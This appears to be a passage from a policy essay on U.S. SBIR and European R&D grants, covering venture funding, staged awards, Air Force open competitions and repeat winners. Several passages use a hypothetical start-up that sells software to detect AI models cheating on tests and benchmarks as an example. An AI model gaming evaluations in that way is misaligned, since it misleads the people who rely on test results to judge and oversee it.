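An award raises a firm's chance of venture funding more when private money is scarce. The effect shrinks by 5.3 points for each standard deviation increase in U.S. venture deals in the two years after the award. But Howell found a larger effect in cities with more venture capital relative to the size of their economies, and called this a puzzle. Firms in those cities may face stiffer competition for investors' attention, and in a city with almost no venture capital, there may be few investors for an award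 to attract.

The size of the award might matter too. In 2008 and 2009, when a first award was $100,000, it raised the chance of venture funding by 8.6 percentage points. In 2010 and 2011, when it was $150,000, the gain was 18 points. But the economy and the supply of venture capital also changed between those years, so the larger award may explain little of the difference.

These comparisons are all weaker evidence than the main result. The cutoff separates winners from losers almost at random, but whether a firm is young or builds solar panels is not random, so young firms may differ from old ones in ways unrelated to money.

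### Does the award vouch for the firm or pay for a prototype?

An award could attract investors in two ways. Investors might see that the government's experts chose the firm and conclude that it is better than they thought, which is a certification effect. Or the firm might spend the money on tests that show investors the technology works, which is a prototyping effect. If certification is what attracts investors, a funder could certify firms without giving them grants and save most of the money.

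Howell used a simple model to separate the two. An investor cannot see the true quality of a technology, *T*, but gets a rough impression of it, *S*. The investor's best estimate is a weighted average of that impression and the average quality of all such firms, *t*:

$$E(T \mid S) = (1-a)\,t + a\,S$$

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the impression becomes more reliable. Suppose the average firm scores 50 and the investor funds any firm with an estimated score of 70 or more. A start-up makes an impression of 80, but the evidence is weak, so *a* is only 0.5. The investor's estimate is 65, and the investor declines. The start-up then builds a prototype that performs as promised. The impression is still 80, but *a* rises to 0.8, which raises the estimate to 74, and the investor funds the start-up.

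A prototype can also lower investors' estimate of a firm. For a firm with an impression of 20, the estimate would fall from 35 to 26. Certification, by contrast, helps every winner. If investors believed that winners average 60 instead of 50, their estimate would rise from 65 to 70 for the first firm and from 35 to 40 for the second, without either firm testing anything.

Certification makes sense only if officials can tell good firms from bad. If they can, firms they ranked higher should do better later, even when compared only with other winners or other losers. Howell found no such pattern near the cutoff. The chance of raising venture capital was roughly flat as rank improved below it, jumped at the cutoff, and was flat again above it. An investor who knew this would learn nothing about a firm's quality from its award.

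A table in the online appendix, which sorts firms by their original rank, complicates that conclusion. After allowing for the award, Howell's estimates for firms ranked seventh to ninth are between 7 and 16 points lower than for those ranked second and third. Officials may be able to spot the weakest proposals even though they can't put the good ones in order. In that case, a win would carry some information, because it would at least rule out a rank near the bottom.

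Howell interviewed about thirty investors, and nearly all thought that the award revealed little about a firm. "SBIRs have no signal value," said Matthew Nordan, then at the venture firm Venrock, who cared about an award only when it gave a company time to prove its concept. A few others thought it was a small positive sign. People don't always know what sways them, so the interviews are weaker evidence than the rankings.

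Another possible explanation is what Howell calls a valuation effect. Extra cash, however founders spend it, might let them strike a deal without giving up too much of their company. If so, the second award should have a much greater effect because it is several times larger, but it had no measurable effect on venture funding.

The remaining explanation is prototyping, which fits the rise in patents and how quickly investors appear. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won a first award in May 2011 to test its generator and mooring lines. That November it raised $1.6 million from venture investors. Its chief executive told Howell that the test results had helped and that the award had no value as a certificate.

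The case for prototyping is still indirect. The department does not monitor how firms spend a first award, and Howell could not link a firm's patents to the work the award paid for. She also assumed that investors judge awards rationally, and she did not rule out certification. Toole and Czarnitzki (2005), in *Biomedical Academic Entrepreneurship Through the SBIR Program*, found that among firms with awards from the National Institutes of Health, those that completed a second award were more likely to raise venture capital afterwards. They read this as consistent with certification, but firms that complete a second award have also spent much more money on their technology, so the result would also fit prototyping.

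### Evidence from Europe

Levratto and Quignon (2021), in *Innovation Performance and the Signal Effect*, studied a European program that gave small firms grants to test an idea. They compared changes over time in recipients and in similar firms without grants. Recipients applied for more patents, as Howell's winners did, and obtained more credit. Levratto and Quignon inferred from the additional credit that the grant had signaled the quality of the firms' projects. Lenders may rely on this signal more than venture investors do. But a grant also gives a firm more cash, which makes it a safer borrower. Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, who applied regression discontinuity to European grants in *The causal effects of R&D grants* (2024), had warned in an earlier version of their paper that the effects of the signal and the money are hard to separate.

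### What the design cannot show

Howell's comparison shows whether an award gives a firm an advantage over a similar rival in raising venture funding, but not whether awards increase the number of venture-backed firms in the country. An investor with money for only one solar company might back the award winner instead of another firm, leaving the total unchanged.

Howell could test whether winners took investors away from losers in the same competition. If they had, losers should have done worse when there were several winners, but they did not. The gap between winners and losers was also not reliably wider when the firms came from the same city, where they would probably approach the same investors. But an investor's second choice might have been a firm that never applied to the department, and Howell had no way to test for harm to those firms.

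The estimate also applies only to firms near the funding line. It can inform a decision to make somewhat more or fewer awards in each competition, but it is a poor guide to the effect of funding the bottom half of the list, because Howell never observed such firms with an award. The setting also limits how widely the result applies, because energy start-ups need more capital and time than most software companies, and the department does not buy the technologies it funds through SBIR, whereas the Air Force might.

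Howell's design does not measure whether the public gets good value. It counts a firm that raises venture capital and makes its investors rich as a success even if nobody else benefits, and it counts a failed firm as a failure even if a whole industry adopts a method the firm published.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

The two best-known earlier studies of SBIR reached opposite conclusions. In 1999 the economist Josh Lerner compared firms that had won awards in the program's first few years, from 1983 to 1985, with a matched sample of firms that had not. The winners grew faster, but only in regions with a lot of venture capital. He thought certification was the main reason. A year later Scott Wallsten published a study of awards from 1990 to 1992. He found no effect on employment and estimated that the grants crowded out firms' own research spending dollar for dollar.

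Lerner's method depends on how well the firms are matched. A researcher can pair two firms of the same size in the same industry, but can't see that one has a better engineer. If the program's reviewers can see this, they will pick that firm, it will grow faster, and the researcher will attribute the faster growth to the award. The National Academies describe this as the problem of "picking winners".

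Larger firms that already did more research won more awards, so a simple comparison would make the awards look effective even if they weren't. Wallsten tried to avoid this by looking at how much SBIR money was available in each firm's field, which no single firm could control. If awards create research, firms should do more of it when their field's budget happens to be large. But the estimate will be wrong if agencies put more money into fields where firms' own research is about to slow down or speed up.

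Howell had a ranked list of the applicants that lost, which neither of the other two studies had, so she had much less need to guess which firms were comparable. Her result therefore deserves more weight than theirs on how an award affects venture funding. But it doesn't directly contradict Wallsten's result, because Wallsten studied firms' own research spending, which Howell did not observe. A firm could use a grant to replace money it had planned to spend on research and still find it easier to raise venture capital later.

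The mix of firms may explain some of the remaining difference. Howell studied firms that had not won from the same offices before, and she found that the effects shrink for older firms and for those with many previous awards. Lerner likewise found smaller returns to additional awards. A company that wins every year has probably already planned the work and could pay for some of it from other income, so a grant is more likely to crowd out the company's own spending. A new firm with no income has little of its own money for the grant to replace.

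### Patents by other firms

The main economic argument for these programs is that outsiders benefit from the firms' research, but none of the studies of winners and losers measures that. In 2014 Howell found that a first award had no effect on how often later patents cited a firm's work, and took this as a hint that few others benefited. But inventors also learn from conversations, former colleagues and taking products apart, and much of this never appears in citations.

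Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan therefore counted patents by technology instead of by firm. The National Academies describe an early version of their work, which uses Department of Energy awards from 2006 to 2017. The department announced about 60 topics a year. Myers and Lanahan compared the wording of each topic with that of existing patents to estimate which of about 10,000 patent classes it was likely to affect. They could then check whether patenting in those classes rose after the money arrived, whoever held the patents.

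The department may choose topics that are already taking off, where patents could rise even without its money. To address this, Myers and Lanahan used differences in state policy. Some states automatically add their own money when a local firm wins a federal SBIR award, and others add nothing. Two technologies may receive the same amount from the department, but if the winners in one are in a state that adds money, that technology gets more in total. The extra money has little to do with how promising the technology is, so any additional patents probably result from the money.

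In the published version of their paper (2022), Myers and Lanahan estimate that for every patent a funded firm produces, others produce about three more, so counting only the winners' patents misses about three-quarters of the total.

The ratio's accuracy depends on matching topics to patent classes correctly, and on states not adding money in response to the technologies their firms work on. The ratio also measures the effect of giving more money to firms that have already won, which may differ from the effect of funding a new firm. Patents are a better record of progress in batteries than in fields where people mostly share what they learn through papers and open code.

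## What the gate and the larger second award add

Howell's strongest results concern first awards, but most of the money goes to second awards. Brown and Howell reported that in 2012 the Department of Energy spent $38 million on 257 first awards and $112 million on 111 second awards. Only firms that had won a first award could apply for a second. The gate is the review between the two awards, and it is meant to let the department stop funding ideas that have failed their test.

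### Why funders pay in stages

A funder with a hundred proposals can't tell which will work. It could fund them all in full, or pay for a cheap test of each and continue only with those that look promising. Testing first lets the funder learn more about each idea while it can still stop funding it.

Suppose a program funds 100 firms, 20 of which have an idea that would work if someone paid to develop it. Every firm gets a first award of $150,000, for a total of $15 million. The reviewers at the gate make mistakes, passing 16 of the 20 good firms and 14 of the 80 bad ones. Those 30 firms each get a second award of $1 million, for a total of $30 million. The program therefore spends $45 million, or about $2.8 million for each good firm that gets a second award.

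| Invented program | Total cost | Good firms carried through | Cost per good firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate passes 16 good and 14 bad firms | $45 million | 16 | $2.8 million |
| Every firm gets $1.15 million at once | $115 million | 20 | $5.75 million |
| Gate passes 30% of both kinds | $45 million | 6 | $7.5 million |

Paying every firm in full loses none of the good ones, but it costs twice as much per good firm because $92 million goes to ideas that don't work. A gate that passes 30% of good and bad firms alike is worse than no gate, because the program pays to test 100 firms and then in effect chooses among them at random. With the same $45 million, it could fund 39 randomly chosen firms in full and carry about eight good ones through instead of six.

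The reviewers only have to do somewhat better than chance, though. A random choice of 30 firms would include six good ones, and the gate pays for itself once the reviewers find eight. Eight is enough only because the test costs just 13% of the full $1.15 million. If it cost half, the reviewers would have to find 13 good firms to match the cost of paying everyone in full.

Some AI assurance firms cost a funder much more to test than others. Staging suits the start-up with the cheating detector, but it saves the funder much less on a benchmark built from unpublished software flaws, because the firm has to buy the flaws before anyone knows whether the benchmark is any good.

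Venture capitalists also invest in stages. In a 1995 study of 794 venture-backed companies, the economist Paul Gompers found that investors checked on progress more often in industries that spent heavily on research and had few physical assets. They kept the option to stop funding companies that were unlikely to go public. William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf later described entrepreneurship as a form of experimentation, since nobody can know in advance which new businesses will succeed.

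However, a founder who expects a bad result to end the funding has a reason to choose a test that the product will pass. The start-up could try its detector only on models that cheat in obvious ways and report that it caught nearly all of them, and the reviewers would learn little. In a 2011 theoretical model, Gustavo Manso showed that the best way to motivate innovation is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. A funder can reduce the temptation to choose an easy test by ending the project without penalizing the firm, for example by letting it come back with a different idea.

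### Second awards at the Department of Energy

The second award had no measurable effect on a firm's chance of raising venture capital. Howell's 2014 paper estimated the effects of the two awards together, and its figures for the second award ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to almost zero. A separate analysis, which used officials' rankings of the firms that applied for second awards, found small gains. All these estimates were imprecise, and the data are compatible with a true gain of up to 12 points. That would be larger than the 9-point gain from a first award, but a second award costs almost seven times as much, so a dollar spent on first awards would still do five or six times as much to attract venture capital.

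Second awards did lead to more patents. In her 2019 report to the department, Howell found that a second award doubled a firm's citation-weighted patents, from an average of 20. The estimate fell to about 1.4 times when she estimated the effects of both awards together. Both estimates exclude firms that had previously won awards from these offices, which made up more than half of the applicants for second awards. When she included them, the gain shrank and was no longer statistically reliable.

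Howell found no significant effect of second awards on employment, payroll, revenue or wages. The comparison behind the 2019 results is weaker than the one for first awards. Many competitions produced at most two applicants for a second award, too few to compare firms on either side of a cutoff, so she compared all the winners with all the losers. If the department chose the better firms, this method made the second award look more useful than it was. This possible bias is a stronger reason to doubt the gain in patents than to doubt the lack of a gain in jobs and revenue.

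A second award may still have benefits that Howell could not measure. It pays for longer, later-stage demonstrations, and she had no data on whether anyone went on to use the technologies. A firm that spends two years preparing a product for customers may also file fewer patents in that time.

### How well the gate sorted firms

Howell's figures also allow a rough check on the gate. Among firms that applied for a second award, 8% of winners and 9% of losers had raised venture capital within two years of their first award. Second-award money typically arrived nearly two years after the first award, so it can have had little influence on these figures. If the reviewers had been picking the firms that investors would soon want, a larger share of winners than losers should have raised venture capital.

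This check has limits. A firm that expects $1 million from the government may put off looking for investors, which would lower the winners' figure. Reviewers may also have been right about firms that never wanted venture capital. But the comparison gives no evidence that this gate was as accurate as the one in the invented example, where good firms were more than four times as likely to pass as bad ones.

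Researchers still often treat a second award as a mark of quality. *Detecting High-Potential SMEs with Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses it as a proxy for a small firm's potential, on the grounds that the technical review is rigorous and the firm must first show that its idea is feasible. The paper also cites Toole and Czarnitzki's evidence that firms with second awards later patent and grow more, though the extra money could also explain this. It acknowledges that some promising firms take venture capital or government contracts instead of a second award, and that some winners never sell anything.

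Reviewers can judge firms only as accurately as the test results allow. In an Issues in Science and Technology article on SBIR reform, Schonander (2026) calls for better feasibility testing and more experimental grantmaking to help firms survive the gap between research and sales. In the invented program, a more informative test would put more good firms among the 30 that pass, at no extra cost if the first award stays the same size.

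### The firms that never reached the gate

Every firm in the invented program goes on to the gate, but at the Department of Energy, 37 of every 100 firms that won a first award never applied for a second. Seven of those 37 raised venture capital within two years of the first award, compared with only about five of the 63 that applied. Howell calls this adverse selection because the firms that applied for the larger award were the weaker ones, at least in investors' judgment.

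The department barred a firm from applying if an outside investor owned more than half of it, and some firms sold that much after their first award. This rule probably explains only some of the missing applications, since a single early funding round seldom gives investors a majority.

In a later summary of her research for NBER, Howell also blames a requirement that the firm not change its business strategy. Start-ups often learn from a first test that a different product or customer would suit them better. Such a firm had to choose between the second grant and the better plan. The requirement would be particularly awkward in AI assurance. A company might win a first award to test chatbots, then find a year later that customers want help monitoring agents that act on their own. It would still have to pursue the chatbot plan to get the $1 million.

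Other grantees told Howell that the applications and progress reports were so burdensome that another grant was often not worth the trouble once they had private money. Oscilla Power, the wave-energy company, did win a second award. Its chief executive, Rahul Shendure, told her that $1 million was significant compared with what the company hoped to raise privately, but that applying might not have been worth it after a $10 million round.

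Some of the missing firms had found that their idea didn't work, so the department did not have to reject them. Howell learned of all these reasons from interviews with grantees and officials and could not measure how many firms each one affected.

A firm that leaves because it has found investors is a success for the first award and saves the public $1 million. Suppose that in the invented program ten of the 20 good firms find investors after their first award and skip the gate. The reviewers pass eight of the other ten, along with the same 14 bad firms. The program now spends $37 million, or $4.6 million for each good firm that gets a second award, but only $2.1 million for each good firm that finds money from either source. The program as a whole does better than before, but its larger awards do worse because only eight of the 22 winners are good, compared with 16 of 30 before.

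The rule on changing plans is harder to defend than the departures, because it can exclude a strong firm that still needs the money. Adverse selection also limits Howell's estimates, which measure only what $1 million did for the firms that applied. A second award might have done more for some of the firms that didn't apply.

### Moving the money into first awards

The second award seems to have done little, and the $112 million the department spent on second awards in 2012 could have paid for about 750 more first awards at $150,000 each. Howell estimated that this change would have multiplied the program's effect on venture funding by at least 2.5.

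By her figures, each first award raises a firm's chance of venture funding by 9 percentage points, so the 257 first awards of 2012 would lead to about 23 additional venture-backed firms. If second awards had the largest effect compatible with the data, 12 points, the 111 of them would add 13 more, for a total of 36. Spending all the money on first awards would produce about 91, or two and a half times as many. If second awards had no effect, it would produce almost four times as many as the actual split between first and second awards. Howell's 2019 report applies the same calculation to citation-weighted patents and again arrives at a factor of about 2.5.

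In 2014 Howell presented the shift toward first awards as one of her study's main policy implications, but by 2019 she cautioned that the calculation was not a recommendation. One of her reasons was that many firms may apply for a first award mainly for the chance at a second. The head of the SBIR program in the department's renewable energy office told her there was considerable anecdotal evidence for this, such as grantees who reported their progress in far more detail than the rules required. Without the second award, some good firms might not apply.

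The department would also have to fund firms much further down its lists. Four times as many awards would mean funding six or seven of the roughly ten applicants in an average competition, and Howell's 9-point estimate comes from firms near the old cutoff. In her data, firms ranked seventh to ninth did worse than those near the top. Howell saw no sign that winners took funding from losers, but several hundred more firms seeking money in the same year could well have competed for the same investors.

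A smaller shift is easier to justify. The department could have moved a quarter of the money, for example, and watched whether applicant quality fell. It could also have made first awards larger instead of more numerous. Howell found larger gains once the award had risen to $150,000, so this might help, though the venture market changed over the same years. No award in the data was large enough to show whether the effect would keep growing at $300,000, roughly today's standard ceiling.

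### Larger grants in Europe

In 2014 the European Union launched the SME Instrument, which copied much of SBIR's design and had a budget of about €3 billion over seven years for small and medium-sized firms. It offered €50,000 for a feasibility study and between €500,000 and €2.5 million for developing and demonstrating a product. Unlike the American programs, it let firms apply for the larger grant without first winning the smaller one. The larger grants took about 90% of the budget.

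Four outside experts scored each proposal for a larger grant, working remotely and without seeing one another's scores. Impact, excellence and the quality of the plan were worth up to five points each. The agency added up the median scores, ranked the proposals and funded them in order until the money for that competition ran out. The experts did not know how many grants there would be, so Santoleri and colleagues could use regression discontinuity much as Howell had.

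Santoleri and colleagues studied 176 competitions held between 2014 and 2017, with 14,904 applications and 719 grants. The average grant was €1.6 million, and the typical applicant was five years old with eight employees. The larger grants improved almost every outcome the researchers measured.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of a larger grant | Average among applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Investment over about two years, relative to the firm's assets | up by 0.44 to 0.68 | 0.25 |
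| Citation-weighted patents | up 15% to 31% | |
| Chance of applying for a patent | up 8 to 15 percentage points | 8% |
| Chance of raising private equity | up 7 to 11.7 percentage points | 4% |
| Number of employees | up 24% to 33% | |
| Revenue | up 28% to 48%, but imprecise | |

Private equity here means investment in shares of companies that are not on the stock market, including venture capital. Firms with grants were also less likely to fail. Younger and smaller firms gained most, as at the Department of Energy. The effects were also larger in poorer countries and regions, where firms have fewer other sources of money. The researchers had no data on research spending, so they could not test directly for crowding out, but the rise in investment makes complete crowding out unlikely.

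The program also included a near-experiment on whether certification alone helps a firm. Proposals that scored at least 12 out of 15 but went unfunded because the budget had run out received a certificate called the Seal of Excellence. Firms with the seal did no better afterwards than other firms without grants. But as Santoleri and colleagues noted in the 2020 version of their paper, this is an imperfect test of certification, because investors could also tell from the seal that the firm had ranked below the winners.

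That 2020 version also covers the €50,000 grants, which generally had no significant effect on the firms that won them. The researchers attribute this to the grants' small size and to the work they funded, which was a long way from a product. Much of it was market analysis and business planning, and a business plan gives investors less reason to believe in a technology than a working prototype does. The agency later dropped these grants.

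Levratto and Quignon found the opposite for both kinds of grant. In their study, the €50,000 grants led to more patent applications, at a cost of €90,000 to €102,000 per additional patent, while the larger grants had no significant effect on patenting. But they could not match winners with other firms on the quality of the proposals that the experts read, so good proposals may explain some of the small grants' apparent benefit.

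The same weakness can't explain why they found no effect for the larger grants, since better proposals should have made those look effective too. But their sample covers only the program's first year and includes so few winners that they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Santoleri and colleagues had four years of competitions and the experts' full rankings, so their results deserve more weight on both kinds of grant. We know less about whether €50,000 can ever be enough than about whether €1.6 million helps.

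### Why the results differ

Grants of more than $1 million seem to have worked in Europe and to have done little at the Department of Energy. The simplest explanation is that the firms were in different situations. Only about 12% of the European applications came from firms that had already won the small grant, so for most winners the large grant was their first help from the program. Every American firm that applied for a second award had already spent $150,000 of public money on its idea. If a prototype is what convinces investors, the first award had already paid for it, and the second could add only the benefit of another $1 million.

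The European program also avoided losing firms before the gate, because it had no gate between the two grants. A strong firm could ask for the full amount when it first applied. At the Department of Energy, the strongest firms had up to a year to find investors, change their plans or tire of the paperwork before they could ask for the larger award, and many no longer needed the money by the time it arrived. The European results therefore support giving large grants to young firms, but are not evidence that staging works.

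Competition was much tougher in Europe, where about one application in 21 won a grant. The Department of Energy made 111 second awards in a year when it made 257 first awards, so a firm that applied for a second award had a good chance. The strongest applicants may need the money least, so tougher selection does not by itself make a grant more effective. But it meant that the European study compared winners with losers that were also very good, and all the losers close to the cutoff held the Seal of Excellence.

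The European grant also differed from SBIR in requiring firms to contribute. It normally covered 70% of a project's cost, so a firm with an average grant of €1.6 million had to find about €700,000 elsewhere. Some of the rise in investment and private equity in Europe may reflect firms meeting this condition. That would still be new money for the project, but the matching rule would have contributed as much to it as the grant did. The rule may also exclude very young firms that have neither €700,000 nor an investor willing to provide it.

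Chance could also account for part of the gap. Howell's main patent estimate for second awards rests on 408 applications, compared with almost 15,000 in the European data, and her estimates for venture funding do not rule out a gain as large as Europe's. The two programs look more alike in cost per patent. Santoleri and colleagues calculate that the European grants produced about 0.76 patents per million euros, close to the 0.88 to 0.96 they take from Myers and Lanahan's study of SBIR.

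## What changes when the government is also the customer

The Department of Energy pays firms to develop solar panels and wave generators but seldom buys them, so a firm that completes its second award has to find customers elsewhere. The Department of Defense often wants to use the product itself. *Procuring innovation* (Stivella, 2023) notes that the defense department signs contracts with its SBIR firms instead of giving them grants, even for a first award, and that it may buy the finished product in Phase III. The department signed almost 300 Phase III contracts in 2022.

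iRobot shows how well this can work. The company won a defense award in 1998 to develop PackBot, a robot that finds and disarms bombs. The department bought the robot, and iRobot used the same technology in Roomba, its vacuum cleaner. But a large public buyer could also keep a firm busy with research contracts for years without anyone using what it makes. Economists have been able to compare these outcomes because the Air Force changed how it chose projects.

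### Two kinds of competition at the Air Force

The Air Force traditionally wrote very narrow topics, such as one for a coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it also began to hold open competitions, which did not restrict the technology. Officials worried that the big defense contractors had become less inventive and that SBIR was not bringing in new firms.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared specified and open competitions that ran at the same time. Howell again had access to the scores of losing applicants. The main sample is 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,227 entered specified competitions and 1,056 entered open ones.

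Three evaluators scored each proposal independently on its technology, its team and its commercial prospects. The Air Force added up the scores and set the cutoff according to how much money it had. No evaluator could easily push a favourite over the line, because the scores often disagreed: 81% of applicants had at least one score that overlapped with those on the other side of the cutoff. The researchers could therefore use regression discontinuity, as Howell had before. In simplified form, their equation is:

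$$Y_{i} = \beta_1 Award_{iT} + \beta_2\,(Award_{iT}\times Open_T) + g(Rank_{iT}) + \delta\,Score_{iT} + \alpha_T + \varepsilon_{iT}$$

The equation works like Howell's earlier one, except that it separates open competitions from specified ones. *Award* equals 1 if the firm won in competition *T*, and *Open* equals 1 if that competition was open. The effect of a specified award is β₁, and the effect of an open award is β₁ + β₂. The remaining terms again adjust for evaluators' ratings and differences between competitions.

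| | Open award | Specified award |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length of first award | about $50,000, 3 months | $150,000, 9 months |
| Proposals per winner | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Effect on chance of venture funding | up 12 points | none |
| Effect on chance of a defense contract outside SBIR | up 11.4 points | down 8.6, not significant |
| Effect on chance of a patent | up 8.9 points | down 8.7, weakly significant |
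| Effect on chance of more than one further SBIR award | none | up 9.3 points, weakly significant |

The Air Force's open award was cheaper than the Department of Energy's award and had a larger effect. It raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital by 12 percentage points, so the Air Force had to make about eight awards for each additional firm that raised it, at a cost of roughly $420,000, compared with $1.7 million at the Department of Energy. The Air Force figure is probably too low. A Cato Institute brief by the same researchers, based on their 2021 draft, reported a gain of only 5.4 points, which would put the cost at about $930,000. The later version, which gives the 12-point estimate, follows firms for longer and leaves out previous winners, so the two estimates do not measure quite the same thing. Neither cost includes the second awards that many of these firms went on to win.

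The result for defense contracts is less certain than the one for venture funding. The estimated gap between open and specified awards is 20 points, but the 95% range runs from about 1 to 39, and much of the gap comes from an imprecise negative estimate for specified awards. When Howell and colleagues added all proposals since 2003, bringing the total to 21,365, the gap in contracts fell to 9.4 points while the gap in venture funding stayed close to 11. The outcome is also a loose measure of whether the military adopted the technology that the award paid for, because it counts any contract above $50,000, even one that doesn't involve that technology.

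Specified awards had no positive effect on venture funding, patents or outside contracts even between 2003 and 2016, before the open competitions existed. Their lack of effect therefore can't be explained simply by the open competitions taking the best projects.

### Better applicants or a better question?

Open competitions attracted different firms. Almost 10% of their applicants had already raised venture capital, compared with 2% in the specified competitions, and more came from places like Silicon Valley. If the open competitions' results were due only to these firms being better able to profit from an award, the Air Force could have achieved the same results by advertising its old topics in San Francisco.

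Adjusting for each firm's age, size and field of technology hardly changed the estimates. The researchers then compared broader and narrower topics within the specified program. To measure breadth, they used software to convert each proposal's abstract into numbers representing its wording, then calculated how much the proposals in each competition differed. Winning in one of the narrower topics lowered a firm's chance of a patent by 3.4 percentage points, while winning in one of the broadest third raised it by 4. The applicants in both groups were similar. However, the broader topics did not increase venture funding, and their advantage in defense contracts was no longer statistically reliable after controlling for firms' characteristics.

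Among 507 firms that had applied to specified competitions before trying an open one, winning the open award raised the chance of a defense contract by about 15 percentage points and of a highly original patent by 11. The gain in venture funding was about 6 points and not statistically reliable.

Together these tests make a good case that openness itself leads to more inventive work, but the case is weaker for venture funding. In the younger half of the sample, an open award raised the chance of venture funding by 22 percentage points more than a specified award did, but the two had almost the same effect in the older half. An investor who wants fast-growing start-ups will probably ignore a 20-year-old research contractor whatever competition it wins, and Howell and colleagues accept that venture funding depends more on who applies.

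### A customer to show to investors

The most likely explanation for the effect of a first award at the Department of Energy was that it paid for a prototype. That explanation doesn't fit the Air Force, where an open award paid for three months of work and a written report. In one round the award rose to $75,000, and the results were similar.

In those three months, the firm had to show that its product could work for some part of the Air Force that might want to buy it. Howell and colleagues argue that the firm could then go to investors with evidence of a very large potential customer. Aevum, a company that designs rockets launched from drones, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. About half of the later defense contracts in the data came from outside the Air Force, so the potential customer was larger than the Air Force alone.

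This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the results and did not observe what firms told investors. The prospect of a second award, worth about $830,000 on average, may also have helped. Later open competitions gave investors another reason to invest by offering to match outside money in the second stage. However, venture funding rose even when no match was available. Winning the second award had no measurable effect of its own, which was also the case at the Department of Energy.

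Larger companies also spend more on research when they expect a government sale. *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2025) studies publicly traded US companies and argues that a federal research contract often carries an unwritten promise that the firm will get the production contract without competing for it if it does the research well. An earlier version of the paper, *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (2021), estimated that an extra $10 million in research contracts led companies to spend $4.7 million more of their own money on research. Belenzon and Cioaca give the example of Blue Origin, which lost a NASA competition to develop a moon lander in 2021 and then offered to cover up to $2 billion of the costs if NASA would let it back in.

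The prospect of a government contract leads companies to spend more of their own money on research, but this effect may not extend to start-ups. Belenzon and Cioaca found it mainly in large companies that both do research and make products, and only for early-stage research. Such a company can afford to spend money now for the chance of a contract in five years. A start-up with six employees usually can't, unless an investor also expects the contract to come. The effect has also weakened as the government has increasingly separated research contracts from production contracts.

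Selling to the government does not necessarily make a firm more inventive. Stivella compared firms that had won a Phase III defense contract with firms that had won only first and second awards. The Phase III winners later received about $1 million a year more in other defense contracts, but they did not patent more. He does not claim that the Phase III contract caused either result, because officials choose the winners and there is no list of firms that narrowly missed out to compare them with.

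### The dispute over repeat winners

Critics of SBIR complain about "SBIR mills", firms that live on one research award after another and have little interest in selling a product. The Air Force study offers some of the best evidence for this. Winning a specified award in 2017–19 raised the chance of winning more than one further SBIR award by 9.3 percentage points, about three times the average rate. That estimate is only weakly significant, but the estimate for 2003–16, 5.7 points, is firmer. Because the study compares near-identical winners and losers, the effect can't be explained simply by good firms continuing to win.

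The average winner of a specified award did not win more contracts outside SBIR, which suggests that the award did not make it more useful to the military in general. A first award may still teach a firm what an Air Force laboratory needs, and so improve its next proposal.

Open awards had no such effect on further SBIR awards. In 2020, nearly all applicants to open competitions were new to the Air Force program, compared with about 60% of applicants to specified competitions in 2019. But the open competitions were only two years old, so few firms had had time to become repeat applicants, and this is weak evidence about whether they will.

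The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) disagrees. It classes firms that have won more than 50 first awards in five years as experienced. Only 8 to 19 such firms received defense awards in any year from 2012 to 2023, but they won 13% of all first awards. For most of that period, about 60% of their first awards led to second awards, compared with 45% to 50% for other firms. They average 44 different project leaders each, which makes them more like research institutes than typical start-ups. Their share of the Air Force's first awards fell from 12.7% to 6.4%, which the National Academies link closely to the open competitions.

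Cohen, Feldman and Stern, who took part in the reviews, defend these firms in Issues in Science and Technology. They argue that defense research is specialised and full of rules, so the department needs small firms that have learned how to do it and can keep skilled engineers employed in fields where private demand comes and goes. They accept that some firms may deserve scrutiny but reject the claim that winning many awards is suspicious in itself. They also dislike the new law's limits on proposals.

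An often-quoted figure is that SBIR firms attract more than $4 of other defense money for every SBIR dollar. Between 2012 and 2020, the Defense Department spent $13.5 billion on first and second awards, and the recipients won another $59.2 billion in defense contracts. The National Academies warn that this is not a return on investment, because the $59.2 billion is further government spending. The ratio also doesn't show how much of that money the firms would have won without SBIR. If a company with a $500 million defense business wins one $150,000 award, all of its later contracts can count towards the total.

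The National Academies also compared SBIR firms with more than 34,000 others that did federal research without a defense SBIR award. The SBIR firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to win other defense contracts, and the advantage grew sharply once a firm had five or more first awards. But the SBIR firms were also younger and more likely to patent and raise private money, and the National Academies describe the result as a correlation. The jump at five awards is especially hard to interpret, because the awards may make a firm more capable, or officials may give more awards to firms they already think are capable.

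The two camps' evidence is more compatible than their positions. The Air Force study shows that one additional specified award does little for the typical firm near the cutoff except help it win more such awards, but not that a firm with 60 awards is useless to the military. The National Academies show that other parts of the department willingly pay many experienced firms, which suggests those firms produce something of value. That doesn't establish that SBIR made them valuable, or that newcomers would have done worse with the money.

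Among SBIR firms that won other defense contracts of at least $1.5 million, 85% were doing more research for the Department of Defense, and only about 15% had contracts to supply it with goods or other services. The National Academies note that a new weapon can take many years to reach the field and that small firms often sell through larger contractors, whose purchases are hard to trace. Software should take less time to field than a weapon, but a start-up that sees the military as a future customer should be prepared for its second contract to be for research too.

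### Naming the test or inviting proposals

An Air Force official who had heard that AI models cheat on tests might write a specified topic asking for a tool that detects cheating by one kind of model on one cybersecurity benchmark. The start-up described earlier, whose software detects when AI models cheat, could build it, but such a narrow tool might soon be out of date. In an open competition, the start-up could offer the method it already sells to companies and look for an Air Force office with a use for it.

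The Air Force results favour the open competition, especially for firms like AI assurance startups. When Howell and colleagues excluded firms in the aerospace and defense industry, the advantage of open awards in winning defense contracts grew from 9.4 to 16.4 points. They suggest that open competitions work best for technologies with many civilian uses. Tools for testing AI have many such uses. Officials also know less about what is possible in a young field, so they are more likely to ask for the wrong thing.

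The military may still have good reasons to name a test. It may know about a failure that outsiders have never heard of, such as an image-recognition system that mistakes ambulances for trucks in snow. It may also need to compare several AI systems on the same measure, which is impossible if every firm brings its own. But if officials know exactly what test they want, they can often buy it through an ordinary contract and don't need a research program to find it.

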